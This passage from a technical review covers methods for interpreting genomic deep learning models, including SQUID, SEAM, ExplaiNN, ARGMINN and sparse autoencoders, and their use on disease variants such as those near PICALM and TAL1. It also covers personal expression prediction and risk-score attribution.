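Another approach is to train the network to learn a smoother function. Mixup does this by training on blends of two sequences and their labels, while other methods add random noise to the inputs or change them in ways chosen to mislead the network. Many of the 390 networks described above were trained in these ways. Another option is to replace the ReLU in the first layer with an exponential function, which amplifies strong motif matches much more than weak ones.

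An attribution prior acts on the maps directly. During training, the network minimises

prediction error + λ × penalty(importance map),

where λ sets how much the look of the map counts. The penalty can be the size of the average gradient μ, which discourages gradients that point outside the simplex. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2020 method that uses the Fourier transform, which splits a map into slow and rapid variation along the sequence. A penalty on the rapid part favours maps whose scores rise and fall over whole motifs rather than from one letter to the next.

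However, a prior builds the expected answer into the model. If training penalises ragged maps, a smooth map is no longer evidence that the underlying biological effects vary smoothly along the sequence. The penalty could also suppress a real effect that depends on a single letter.

### Choosing and averaging networks

One can also leave training alone and pick the network with the best maps. On real data this requires a measure that works without knowing the true motifs. Majdandzic and colleagues proposed consistency, reasoning that real motifs recur across sequences and noise does not. Their simpler measure takes the highest-scoring 10% of positions in each map and counts the six-letter words found there. It then compares the word frequencies with those in the sequences as a whole:

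KL = Σ p(w) · log[p(w) / q(w)].

Here p(w) is the share of word w in the high-scoring stretches and q(w) is its share overall. If high scores fall at random, the two shares are equal and the sum is zero. The sum grows as the scores concentrate on a few words. A second measure averages the corrected scores over three-letter windows and tests whether the resulting patterns form tight clusters.

In the simulations, both measures followed the signal-to-noise ratio, though not exactly. The team then applied them to 26 existing networks that predict accessibility in 15 human cell lines. The most accurate networks did not have the most consistent maps. Some slightly less accurate networks showed known motifs more clearly, so a researcher who mainly wants to interpret a model might reasonably choose one of those.

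Consistency scores can also mislead. A network that has learned a few motifs well will score higher than one that has learned many, and a motif whose effect really depends on the surrounding sequence will look inconsistent. A network that highlights Tn5's sequence preference in every region would also score well.

Averaging the maps of several training runs avoids having to choose. Noise that differs between runs shrinks with the square root of their number. If single maps correlate at 0.58 and the differences between runs are independent, the average of five maps should correlate with the average of another five at

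5 × 0.58 / (1 + 4 × 0.58) = 0.87.

Averaging can't remove errors that all the networks share. Five networks trained on the same uncorrected ATAC-seq data will all have learned Tn5's preference.

An ensemble of five also takes five times as much computation to explain. Distillation reduces this by training one new network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's average predictions, so users need maps from only one network. The averages also contain less noise than the original measurements, which leaves the student less noise to fit. The student's gradients can still point outside the simplex, so it still needs the gradient correction.

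### SQUID: fitting a simple model to the network

A gradient describes a network at a single point, and ISM describes it one letter away. SQUID, which Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, covers a wider neighbourhood. It treats the network as if it were a laboratory assay and imitates a mutagenesis experiment:

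1. Make 100,000 copies of a sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%.
2. Run the network on all of them.
3. Fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to the predictions and use its weights as the importance map.

The surrogate first adds up one weight per letter and then passes the sum through a curve g:

φ = θ₀ + Σ θ(l, b) · x(l, b), and ŷ = g(φ).

The curve g is a combination of S-shaped functions. A third component describes how widely the network's predictions scatter around ŷ, which can differ between high and low predictions. To model interactions, users can also add a weight for each pair of letters. All 100,000 inputs are real DNA, so the network's behaviour outside the simplex can't affect the result, and small ripples average out across the inputs.

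The curve is there because the effects of mutations don't simply add up. At a binding site for AP-1 (TGAGTCA), nearly every combination of two or more changes lowered the network's prediction almost to the background level. Suppose the intact site gives a prediction of 4, either of two mutations alone lowers it to 1, and the background is 0.5. An additive model would predict 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 for the double mutant, but the network would predict about 0.5. For one typical sequence, the squared correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the network's was 0.862 with the curve and 0.584 without it.

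Mutating many letters at once also helps with redundant motifs. At a mutation rate of 10%, a seven-letter site stays intact in 0.9^7 = 48% of copies, so about 27% of copies lose both sites of a redundant pair. In the model y = min(1, a + b), even a straight-line fit to these copies would give each site a weight of about 0.52, whereas ISM gives each a weight of zero.

Seitz and colleagues tested whether SQUID produces similar attribution maps for the same motif in different sequences. For each transcription factor, they took 50 genomic sequences containing its preferred site, computed a map for each, adjusted the maps for overall scale, and measured how far each map was from the average. They did this for nine combinations of factor and network. SQUID's maps varied less than those from the methods that earlier studies of these networks used, which included ISM, gradients and DeepLIFT.

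Low variation is a good sign only if the network uses the site in the same way each time, because a method that returned an identical motif for every sequence would also get a perfect score. The paper also reports better predictions of the effects of single-letter variants, which is harder to achieve by smoothing alone. SQUID's advantage is in single maps, and it may add little for finding general rules. When the team averaged 50 maps around Nanog sites, ISM and DeepLIFT showed the regularly spaced A- and T-rich stretches as well as SQUID did.

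SQUID requires much more computation than ISM. DeepSTARR, a network that predicts enhancer activity in fruit-fly cells, takes in 249 letters, so ISM needs 747 extra predictions, while SQUID needs 100,000. SQUID's documentation, *squid nn*, lists an expected run time of 4 minutes for a DeepSTARR example on one V100 graphics processor. That is practical for a single enhancer, but analyzing 100,000 sequences at that speed would take about nine months. Nagai and colleagues likewise consider such analyses practical only for selected regions.

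### SEAM: clustering the maps of mutants

SQUID summarises the mutants of a sequence in one map. But a few mutations can change which motifs a sequence contains, and a single map would mix the alternatives together. SEAM, which Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues described in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* in October 2025, separates them. Like SQUID, it starts with 100,000 mutants of one sequence, but it computes a full importance map for each, usually with DeepLIFT/SHAP. It then clusters similar maps and averages the maps within each cluster.

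To find which mutations define a cluster, SEAM calculates the entropy at every position, H = −Σ p(b) log2 p(b), where p(b) is the share of the cluster's sequences with letter b. A position that doesn't influence the clustering keeps its original letter in 90% of sequences and has each of the other three in about 3.3%, which gives 0.63 bits. An entropy near zero means the cluster's sequences share the same letter there, so the cluster's pattern depends on it. An entropy well above 0.63 marks a motif that mutations have destroyed in different ways in different sequences.

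In one fruit-fly enhancer, a single mutation turned an activating AP-1 motif into a binding site for the repressor TTK, and DeepSTARR's predicted activity dropped sharply. In another cluster, two mutations together moved the AP-1 motif three letters to the right with little change in activity. An ordinary map would show that the AP-1 motif matters but not what a mutation could turn it into.

The promoter of the human gene *PIK3R3* provides an even clearer example. Two mutations together created a CAAT box motif, raised the predicted activity and reversed the predicted direction of transcription. Either mutation alone did very little, so ISM would have missed the effect. These are all predictions about mutated sequences, and the real promoter may behave differently.

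SEAM also separates each map into a foreground, which changes when motifs break, and a background that stays almost the same in all clusters. Subtracting the background made motifs stand out more clearly. At the promoter of the gene *PPIF*, the background followed the share of G and C bases (GC content). Seitz and colleagues think the backgrounds reflect biology, because models trained on ATAC-seq gave very similar ones to models trained on DNase-seq. That argument isn't conclusive, because both assays involve copying and sequencing short DNA fragments. These steps can depend on GC content, so the two kinds of model may share a technical bias.

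SEAM takes far more computation than SQUID. The paper used 100 shuffled baselines for each of 100,000 maps, which comes to 10 million backward passes for one starting sequence. An ordinary DeepLIFT/SHAP map takes 20. For ChromBPNet, the team averaged over five networks, which raises the total to 50 million. Clustering adds more computation, since 100,000 maps have about 5 billion pairwise distances. Faster attribution methods, smaller libraries and simpler clustering can reduce the computation. Because SEAM works from importance maps, it also has many of their faults, although averaging within clusters removes some of the noise.

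### Models that are readable by design

All these repairs try to explain a network that nobody designed to be explained. The alternative is to build one whose parts have a meaning from the start. ExplaiNN, by Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023), in *ExplaiNN*, consists of many small independent networks called units. Each unit has a single filter, so it can recognise only one pattern, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the units' outputs:

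ŷ = β + Σ w_u · h_u(x),

where h_u(x) is the output of unit u and w_u is its weight. To see what the model has learned, one compares each filter with known motifs and reads off its weight. The contribution of a unit to the prediction for a particular sequence is simply w_u · h_u(x).

ExplaiNN loses little accuracy on some tasks. When it predicted where 50 transcription factors bind, its performance levelled off at about 100 units, at which point it beat three ordinary convolutional networks and came close to DanQ, a more complex design. In 81 types of mouse immune cell, its predictions' average correlation with measured accessibility was within 1–2% of a specialised network's.

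The weights are still easy to misread. Several units with CTCF's motif had negative weights for CTCF binding, but their outputs were so small that they contributed almost nothing, so the negative weights don't show that the motif prevents binding. The team also tried to make the units readable in advance by starting each filter from a known motif. Accuracy was much lower when the filters were kept fixed. Letting them change during training restored most of the lost accuracy, but more than 35% of the filters then no longer matched their original motifs.

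ExplaiNN's main limitation is that it can't represent interactions between different motifs. On the fruit-fly enhancer data, its predictions correlated with measured activity at 0.61 for developmental enhancers and 0.71 for housekeeping ones, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for DeepSTARR. Placing certain pairs of different motifs close together raised DeepSTARR's predictions but not ExplaiNN's. ExplaiNN could learn spacing effects between copies of the same motif, since a single unit processes both copies. It also can't handle the long inputs that models like Enformer take.

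Tseng and colleagues prove that no choice of weights would avoid this. Suppose a sequence is active if it contains motifs A and B, or C and D, but inactive if it contains any other pair. If each motif contributes separately to a summed score, the scores of AB and CD add up to the same total as the scores of AC and BD, because both totals include each motif once. AB and CD must each score above the cut-off, and AC and BD must each score below it, so the same total would have to be both more and less than twice the cut-off, which is impossible.

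Their own design, ARGMINN, keeps one motif per filter but allows interactions between motifs. During training, a penalty discourages different filters from responding to the same letters. The filters feed into attention layers, which weigh some positions more heavily than others. Every layer receives the filters' outputs directly, so a high attention score can be traced to a particular motif at a particular position. In a simulation based on the factor REST, whose motif has two halves with variable spacing, the right halves had to appear in the right order and orientation. ARGMINN classified 90.9% of test sequences correctly, compared with 73.4% for ExplaiNN.

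ARGMINN also produced shorter and cleaner lists of motifs. On the simulated SPI1 data, it learned the motif once, while TF-MoDISco, run on a standard network's DeepLIFT/SHAP scores, reported 17 versions of it. But in one accessibility dataset, ARGMINN missed the FOX motif, which a standard network's filters had detected.

On simulated data where only motifs mattered, ARGMINN was more accurate than the standard network and ExplaiNN. On experimental data it was competitive but did not beat the standard network. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to signals such as GC content, which help prediction but which they don't consider useful for understanding regulation. If SEAM's backgrounds turn out to be biological, ARGMINN would be easier to interpret partly because it leaves out real biology. ARGMINN also shows which motifs it used more clearly than exactly how it combined them, because small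 ordinary networks still process the output of each attention layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to make the internal workings of a trained network easier to interpret. Each layer of the trained network represents a stretch of DNA as a list of numbers, and a single number usually mixes several unrelated patterns. The autoencoder converts this list into a longer one in which nearly all entries are zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original list as accurately as possible while using few non-zero entries. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, will represent one recognisable thing, such as a motif.

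Researchers have begun to apply the technique to genomic models. Nagai and colleagues report that it scales well but that the features often don't correspond to clear biological concepts. In feature splitting, one concept is split across several features, so a single motif might have a separate feature for each kind of surrounding sequence. In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases where both apply. A general GATA feature might fail to activate at exactly those GATA sites that also have a TAL motif nearby.

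Researchers usually label a feature by checking which motifs or genome annotations are common where it is active. This shows only a correlation, so a feature that detects high GC content could easily be mistaken for one that detects a promoter motif. Nagai and colleagues suggest virtual perturbation experiments as a more direct test. If a feature represents the GATA motif, inserting the motif into random sequences should activate the feature, and destroying the motif in real sequences should deactivate it.

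## From 2020: explaining disease-associated variants

An importance map explains the prediction for one sequence, but a variant involves two sequences, one with each allele. A map of the reference allele alone can show a binding site that the variant destroys but not one that it creates, so researchers compute a map for each allele and compare them. Corces, Shcherbina and colleagues (2020), in *Single-cell epigenomic analyses implicate candidate causal variants at inherited risk loci*, used this comparison as the last filter in a search through thousands of variants associated with Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. In outline, the workflow has five steps:

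1. List the variants that could explain the association, including those in strong linkage disequilibrium with the top ones.
2. Keep the variants that lie in accessible DNA in a relevant cell type.
3. Run a model of that cell type on both alleles and subtract the predictions to get the variant effect score.
4. Compute an importance map for each allele and look for a motif that appears in only one of them.
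5. Find the gene that the regulatory element probably controls, for example from measurements of which stretches of DNA lie close together in the nucleus.

Step 4 has a convenient property when the scores add up to the difference from a baseline, as DeepLIFT's do. If both alleles use the same baseline sequences, the baseline prediction cancels out:

Σ [C_alt(l) − C_ref(l)] = f(alt) − f(ref),

where C(l) is the importance score at position l. The difference between the maps therefore divides the variant effect score among the letters. In this invented example, a variant changes the first G of the AP-1 site TGAGTCA to C, and scores outside the site stay the same.

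| | T | G→C | A | G | T | C | A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference map | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Alternative map | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Difference | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.8 |

The prediction falls by 1.8, but the variant's own position accounts for only 0.5 of that. The other six letters are unchanged but contribute less once the site is disrupted. Because attribution scores shrink across the whole site, a researcher can recognise which motif the variant damaged. With a position weight matrix, only the changed letter's score would differ.

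Shuffling each allele separately gives the two alleles different baselines, so subtracting their attribution maps mixes the baseline difference with the variant's effect. Insertions and deletions also shift every letter after them, so the two maps need to be aligned before subtraction.

### A variant near PICALM

Corces and colleagues started with 9,707 variants. Each had reached the usual significance threshold in association studies, overlapped an eQTL signal, or correlated with such a variant at an r² of at least 0.8. To find where the variants might act, the team measured accessibility in 70,631 single cells from the brains of people without cognitive disease. They sorted the cells into 24 clusters and, for each cluster, trained a gkm-SVM, the kind of support vector machine that GkmExplain interprets.

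Geneticists knew that variants near the gene *PICALM* are associated with Alzheimer's disease, but not which variant was responsible. The workflow picked out rs1237999, where people have either G or A. It lies 35,000 letters upstream of *PICALM*, in an element accessible only in oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres. GkmExplain maps for the two alleles indicated that A disrupts a binding site for AP-1. The element also contacts two genes, *PICALM* and *EED*, the latter of which helps keep other genes switched off.

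The team then checked the prediction against measured accessibility. In people with one copy of each allele, the A copy was less accessible in several brain regions. This comparison is a good test because both copies are in the same tissue, so age, illness and sample handling affect them equally. The result supports the predicted loss of accessibility, although a neighbouring variant on the same copy could also cause the difference. It doesn't confirm that AP-1 is the protein involved or show which of the two genes matters for the disease.

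GkmExplain, in silico mutagenesis (ISM) and the older score deltaSVM largely agreed on the variants' effects. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimated effects are correct, because all three methods used the same trained models and would share those models' errors.

The role of oligodendrocytes is also uncertain, because Alzheimer's heritability across the genome was concentrated in DNA accessible in microglia, the brain's immune cells. A result at another gene, *SLC24A4*, fits this pattern better. Of 46 correlated variants in one of its introns (stretches that cells cut out of the gene's RNA), the workflow picked one that disrupts an SPI1 motif in an element specific to microglia. The element contacts the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *RIN3*, which is involved in how cells take in outside material. For Parkinson's disease, the genome-wide analysis did not point to any particular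 cell type, so naming the cell type involved at a given gene is more speculative.

At the gene *KCNIP3*, associated with Parkinson's disease, the evidence pointed to two variants. One disrupts a SOX6 motif in oligodendrocytes and contacts *MAL*, a gene involved in making the insulation of nerve fibres. The other lies inside *KCNIP3*, in an element specific to neurons. A search that relied on importance maps would have missed this second variant, because the model made no strong prediction for it and it matched no known motif. However, its two alleles differed in measured accessibility, and it was associated with *KCNIP3* expression in three brain regions.

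The workflow is also of little use when one association covers a large rearrangement. Around *MAPT*, a major Parkinson's locus, a 1.8-million-letter block comes in two versions, which differ at more than 2,000 positions and by an inversion of about a million letters. The team compared accessibility and DNA contacts between the versions directly.

Alzforum's *Epigenomic Roadmap Points to Causal Genes* reports that the models flagged 174 variants in 48 regions as likely to disrupt binding. Corces and colleagues checked these predictions against differences between alleles in brain tissue, but did not edit the variants into cells. The results are therefore well supported as hypotheses about accessibility, but much less so as hypotheses about disease.

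### Later studies

New mutations, which a child has but neither parent does, are hard to link to disease because most are harmless and each usually occurs in a single family, leaving too few carriers for an association test. Linkage disequilibrium is a lesser obstacle here. In *Functional dissection of human cardiac enhancers and noncoding de novo variants*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used functional experiments to study such mutations in congenital heart disease.

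For common variants, researchers can narrow the list statistically before they use a model. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a 2026 paper on an inflammatory disease of the spine, required at least three of four fine-mapping methods to give a variant more than a 50% probability of being causal. It then ran AlphaGenome on five of the variants that met this threshold, comparing both alleles across all the model's outputs. Narrowing the list first makes a false explanation less likely, because the evidence that each variant is causal doesn't depend on the model. A convincing motif change is also easier to find by chance among 9,707 variants than among five.

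Cancer studies often have far longer lists of variants. Dutta, Obusan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepVRegulome*, examined tumour mutations from 190 people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They adapted a DNA language model, DNABERT, into 464 classifiers, most of which predict whether a particular protein binds a 301-letter sequence. They counted a mutation as disruptive if it lowered the predicted probability from above 0.5 to below it. They found 9,837 mutations that altered binding sites and occurred in more than 10% of patients. Among these and the mutations that affect RNA splicing, 1,352 were associated with survival.

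The cut-off treats very different changes oddly. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as disruptive, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not. The log-odds ratio, which the study also calculates, is

log2[p / (1 − p)] − log2[p′ / (1 − p′)],

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the mutation. It is 0.12 for the first drop and 6.57 for the second.

The number of recurrent mutations is also a reason for caution. A mutation found in more than 10% of the 190 patients is shared by at least 20 people. Sequencing errors in repetitive DNA can produce such recurrence, as can inherited variants that the filters missed. The data also contained over 2.13 million small insertions and deletions but only 932,133 single-letter changes in binding regions, although single-letter changes are usually much more common in tumours.

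Dutta and colleagues used the network's attention weights to show which motifs the mutations disrupt, though Nagai and colleagues describe such weights as often noisy for individual sequences. Dutta's team also compared the classifiers' scores with laboratory measurements of how variants change binding. The average AUROC over 65 transcription factors was 0.611, so a variant that changed binding outranked one that didn't only 61% of the time. On the 17 factors that all the tested models could score, the classifiers did about as well as Enformer, Borzoi and AlphaGenome, so DNABERT alone can't explain the low AUROC.

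The cut-off also excludes any mutation that creates a new binding site. Such mutations can cause disease, including a well-studied form of leukaemia.

### TAL1: an enhancer made by a few extra letters

T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia is a cancer of developing immune cells. In some patients, the cancer cells make too much of the transcription factor TAL1. In 2014, Mansour and colleagues used experiments to trace this to a few extra DNA letters about 7,500 letters from the *TAL1* gene. The insertion creates a binding site for the factor MYB, and this turns an inactive stretch of DNA into a powerful enhancer.

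Other groups found the same mechanism in more patients. *Site- and allele-specific polycomb dysregulation in T-cell leukaemia*, from 2015, sequenced the region in 93 samples and found seven new cases. The insertions were 1 to 9 letters long and all at the same point. They were absent from the normal DNA of the two patients tested, so they had arisen in the tumour. In 60 patients, the researchers could tell whether the cancer cells used one copy of *TAL1* or both, and the insertions occurred only in patients whose cancer cells used one. This fits an enhancer that acts on the gene copy next to it. *Harnessing the MYB-dependent TAL1 5'super-enhancer for targeted therapy in T-ALL* later found insertions at the same position in 20 of 443 patients.

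Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues used this case to demonstrate AlphaGenome, which predicts 5,930 human measurements of 11 kinds and scores a variant on all of them in under a second. They chose predictions for a type of blood progenitor cell, the closest match they had to the cell in which the leukaemia begins. They compared the reference sequence with one in which ACG replaces a single C.

For the mutant, AlphaGenome predicted more of the chemical marks typical of active enhancers at the insertion, fewer repressive marks near the start of *TAL1*, and higher *TAL1* expression. In ISM on the reference sequence, no single-letter change within 40 letters of the site had a predicted effect on *TAL1* expression, so a map of that sequence alone would not have flagged the region. ISM on the mutant showed a MYB motif at the insertion, which the model used to predict higher expression, accessibility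 and enhancer marks.

The team extended the test to other known mutations that activate *TAL1*, including one inside the gene and another beyond its far end. The cancer mutations raised predicted *TAL1* expression more than shuffled insertions of the same length did, and the gap was largest in tissues relevant to the leukaemia, such as the thymus.

This is a success because AlphaGenome was trained on the reference genome, which doesn't contain the insertion. To predict a new enhancer, it had to apply patterns learned elsewhere to a sequence it hadn't seen. The same model also connected the motif to a gene and a cell type.

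But the team knew the answer in advance and chose the gene and cell type accordingly. *Identification of High-Impact cis-Regulatory Mutations Using Transcription Factor Specific Random Forest Models* had shown in 2015 that simpler tools could also find the MYB site if someone knew to look for it. The insertion raised the match to MYB's position weight matrix from 0.844 to 0.949, but it raised the matches for two other factors, GABPA and CEBPB, by similar amounts, so the matrix match alone didn't identify MYB. The score from a model trained on MYB binding in leukaemia cells rose from 0.054 to 0.377, while none of the 45 models for other factors flagged the mutation. AlphaGenome's advantage was that nobody had to specify MYB beforehand.

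We also can't estimate the method's error rate from one recovered mechanism. The shuffled controls show that the predicted effect depends on which sequence is inserted at this site, but not how often a harmless variant elsewhere in the genome would produce an equally convincing motif and explanation. Estimating that would require many variants with known effects, including many with none, chosen before anyone looked at the attribution maps.

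ISM on AlphaGenome also highlighted a second motif near the insertion, similar to those of the ETS family of transcription factors. This motif affected predicted *TAL1* expression only when the insertion was present. Nobody had confirmed this prediction, and the motif's role is unknown. Mutating the motif in leukaemia cells that carry the insertion would be a harder test of the model than finding the MYB motif again.

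Comparing maps can also reveal changes outside enhancers. The variant rs9610445 is associated with lower expression of the gene *APOL4*, and AlphaGenome correctly predicted the decrease. Maps of the two alleles suggested that the variant breaks a splice donor, a signal that marks where cells cut an intron out of RNA. The resulting faulty RNA would explain the lower expression. A model trained only on accessibility could not have found this explanation.

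### Predicting differences between people

Predicting which people express a gene more strongly is a harder test for expression models. In *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) used the genomes of 839 people and measurements of gene expression in their cerebral cortex. For each person and gene, they built the maternal and paternal sequences, ran Enformer on both and averaged the predictions.

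Enformer predicted the expression of the gene *DDX11* very well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured expression across the 839 people. ISM showed that the predictions depended on a single variant, which statistical fine-mapping had identified as causal. The ISM map suggested that the variant extends a motif that represses the gene.

*DDX11* was an exception. Across 6,825 genes, the correlation between predicted and measured expression in different people averaged 0.01. The correlation was significant for 598 genes, but for 195 of those it was negative, meaning the model tended to predict higher expression in people who had lower expression. Yet Enformer was good at distinguishing highly expressed genes from weakly expressed ones, with a correlation of 0.58.

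Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, found the same problem in white blood cell lines from 421 people. They tested Enformer and three other models on 3,259 genes whose expression was known to vary with nearby variants. For all four models, the correlations between predicted and measured expression across people were centred near zero. The models' predictions also often differed on the direction of the variants' effects. For *SNHG5*, three of the four predicted the wrong direction. Averaging the four models' predictions helped only slightly.

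### What the importance maps revealed

Sasse and colleagues used ISM and gradients to find the cause. For 95% of the genes they examined, a simple sum approximated Enformer's predictions well. In terms of ISM scores, it is

ŷ_i ≈ ŷ_ref + ½ Σ ISM_v · g_iv,

where ŷ_i is the prediction for person i, ŷ_ref is the prediction for the reference genome, and g_iv is the number of copies of variant v that the person has (0, 1 or 2). The factor ½ comes from averaging the two parental sequences. If a variant has frequency p, it adds about ½ · ISM_v² · p(1 − p) to the variance of the predictions, ignoring its correlation with other variants. Common variants with large ISM scores therefore dominate. Of 256 genes, 32% had a single such driver variant, and 85% had five or fewer.

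This explains how a model can be so consistently wrong about a gene. With one driver, the prediction rises or falls with the number of copies. If the number of copies correlates with measured expression at 0.5, any positive ISM score gives a correlation of 0.5 between prediction and measurement. Any negative score has the wrong sign, so it reverses the ranking of all 839 people and gives a correlation of −0.5.

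The team compared each driver's ISM sign with the direction of its association with expression. In genes with backwards predictions, almost all drivers had signs that disagreed with that direction. By the argument above, this must be true for a gene with one driver, so the comparison mainly identifies which variants cause the backwards predictions. The maps around the drivers were more informative about why the errors occur. The team found no motif that was common around the drivers, and most drivers did not lie in a coherent motif. The errors therefore look like the rough, scattered responses that make importance maps noisy, rather than the result of Enformer learning one motif backwards, which would have been easier to fix.

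Huang and colleagues also found that the four models agreed more on the size of the correlation for a gene than on its sign. They concluded that models identify important variants but often get the direction of their effects wrong. That may be partly right, but linkage disequilibrium could also explain the result. If a variant with no effect on expression correlates at 0.8 with the causal one, a model that wrongly relies on it will still reach 80% of the correlation that the causal variant would give, and the sign could be positive or negative. Models can therefore agree on size without having found the causal variant. Sasse and colleagues partly guarded against this by comparing Enformer with predictors that gave every variant a random weight.

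Both groups suspected that the training data were partly responsible. The models had learned from one reference genome, which shows how genes differ from one another but not how the same gene differs between people. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* (2023) found that such models also make little use of distant enhancers. That can't fully explain the backwards predictions, since Huang and colleagues found many of them even for genes with a strong eQTL close by.

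PrediXcan, a much simpler method, did better. It also predicts expression as a weighted sum of variant copies, but it gets the weights by fitting a separate regression for each gene to people's variants and measured expression, rather than from a sequence model. Among 1,570 genes, it significantly predicted expression for 921, compared with 162 for Enformer, and it got the direction right for all 921. This shows that the variants contain much information that Enformer missed. But PrediXcan can give weight to variants that are merely correlated with the causal one, and it can't score a variant absent from its training data, so it can't replace a sequence model when a patient has a rare variant.

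### Progress since 2023

Newer models better predict whether a variant raises or lowers expression. On eQTLs with a fine-mapped causal variant, AlphaGenome reached an average AUROC of 0.80 on this task, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi. With a score cutoff chosen so that 90% of the predicted directions are correct, AlphaGenome covers 41% of these eQTLs and Borzoi covers 19%. Part of the improvement seems to come from training on mutated DNA. The final version of AlphaGenome learned to reproduce earlier versions' predictions on randomly mutated sequences, and leaving out the mutations lowered its score for direction by 0.06.

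Predicting the size of an effect remains difficult. For 17,675 eQTLs, AlphaGenome's scores had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects, but the correlation between their absolute values was only 0.10, so most of the agreement came from getting the direction right.

The same limits appear in disease studies. Avsec and colleagues applied AlphaGenome to 18,537 credible sets. Each set contains the variants that remain candidates for one association after fine-mapping. The model assigned a direction of effect to at least one variant in 49% of the sets, using a cut-off that gave 80% accuracy on eQTLs. When the team weighted each variant by its probability of being causal, the figure fell to 11%. The higher figure includes many variants that probably have nothing to do with the disease.

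A model that does well on single variants may still do poorly on whole personal sequences, and Avsec and colleagues did not test AlphaGenome on those. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* tested it on such sequences for 300 genes and found it significantly better than Enformer. However, Dubey and Shen (2026) conclude in their review, *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning*, that deep models still struggle to beat linear ones at predicting differences in gene expression between people.

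Training on many people's genomes has so far only partly solved this problem. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* presents Variformer, a version of Enformer trained further on personal sequences and blood expression data from 670 people. It was better than Enformer at predicting differences in expression between new people, but only for genes in its training data. Variformer appears to have learned which variants are associated with higher expression at particular genes, much as PrediXcan does, without learning rules that apply to other genes.

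*BEND 2.0* (2026), a set of tests for DNA models, found the same pattern with linear models for 729 people and 557 genes. To measure how much personal DNA helped, it compared predictions from each person's own sequence with predictions made after shuffling the sequences among people. For genes used in training, the correct DNA raised the correlation with measured expression by 0.036 with 1,000-letter inputs and by 0.062 with 8,000-letter inputs. For new gene regions, the gain was practically zero. This result is less surprising than Variformer's failure, because a linear model assigns weights to fixed positions, and the 500th letter near one gene has no particular relation to the 500th letter near another.

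## From 2021: explaining risk scores computed from a person's variants

PrediXcan's input is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that a person has of each variant, not the DNA sequence. Most models that predict disease risk, or traits such as height, from a person's genome take the same kind of input. It doesn't include the letters around a variant, so these models can't recognise a motif. They learn only whether people with more copies of a variant tend to have a higher or lower risk.

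An importance score in a risk model therefore differs from one in a sequence-to-function model, where researchers can look for a motif around a high-scoring letter. It shows how much a variant changed the predicted risk, which is based on which variants and diseases occurred together in the people used for training. The variant may damage an enhancer, or it may have no effect and just be common among people who have the disease for other reasons.

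### The additive score

Most polygenic risk scores are weighted sums. An association study estimates a weight w_j for each variant j, and a person's score is Σ w_j · g_j, where g_j is the number of copies of variant j that the person carries (Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert, *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy*, 2026). Here is an invented score with three variants, for a person with two copies of A, two of B and one of C.

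| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | |
| Copies | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| Weight × copies | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average copies in the population | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | |
| Contribution relative to average | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

The values in the third row depend on which letter one counts. Counting the other letter at C would give C a weight and a contribution of +0.20, with a constant of −0.40 to keep the total the same. In the last row, C contributes −0.10 whichever letter one counts. The values in that row are also the Shapley values when the variants are independent. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that, for a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its deviation from its average.

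### Variants that people inherit together

Now suppose A and B are in perfect linkage disequilibrium, so each person has as many copies of A as of B. The two weights then affect the score only through their sum, 0.40. Any other pair of weights with that sum would leave each person's score unchanged, but the explanation would divide the contribution differently between A and B.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Sum |
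|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.40 |

In the last row, B even looks protective. No amount of data from this population could show which row is right, so the choice of row depends on how the model was trained. A penalty on the squared weights favours an even split, because 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08 is less than 0.40² = 0.16. The lasso penalises the absolute weights, so its penalty is the same for every split without negative weights. If the correlation is slightly less than perfect, the lasso tends to keep whichever variant fits a little better and drop the other.

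Shapley values don't settle the matter, because they require a prediction for a person whose variants are only partly known, and there are two ways to make one. Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown variants without regard to the known ones. If all the weight is on A, they give A 0.40 and B nothing. Observational Shapley values fill in the unknown variants from people who match on the known ones. Knowing either A or B then reveals the other, so each gets 0.20, whichever row of the table the model uses.

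*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares observational and interventional values on biological data. With a lasso model, observational values found more of the true features, but interventional values did better with a model that already spread its weight across correlated inputs. Spreading credit across correlated variants makes a causal variant less likely to be missed, but it also gives credit to neighbours that have no effect.

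Neural networks have the same problem. *Deep interpretability for GWAS* (2020), an early application of DeepLIFT to such networks, recommends repeating the training and interpretation with several random seeds because causal and non-causal variants are correlated.

### Testing four methods on height

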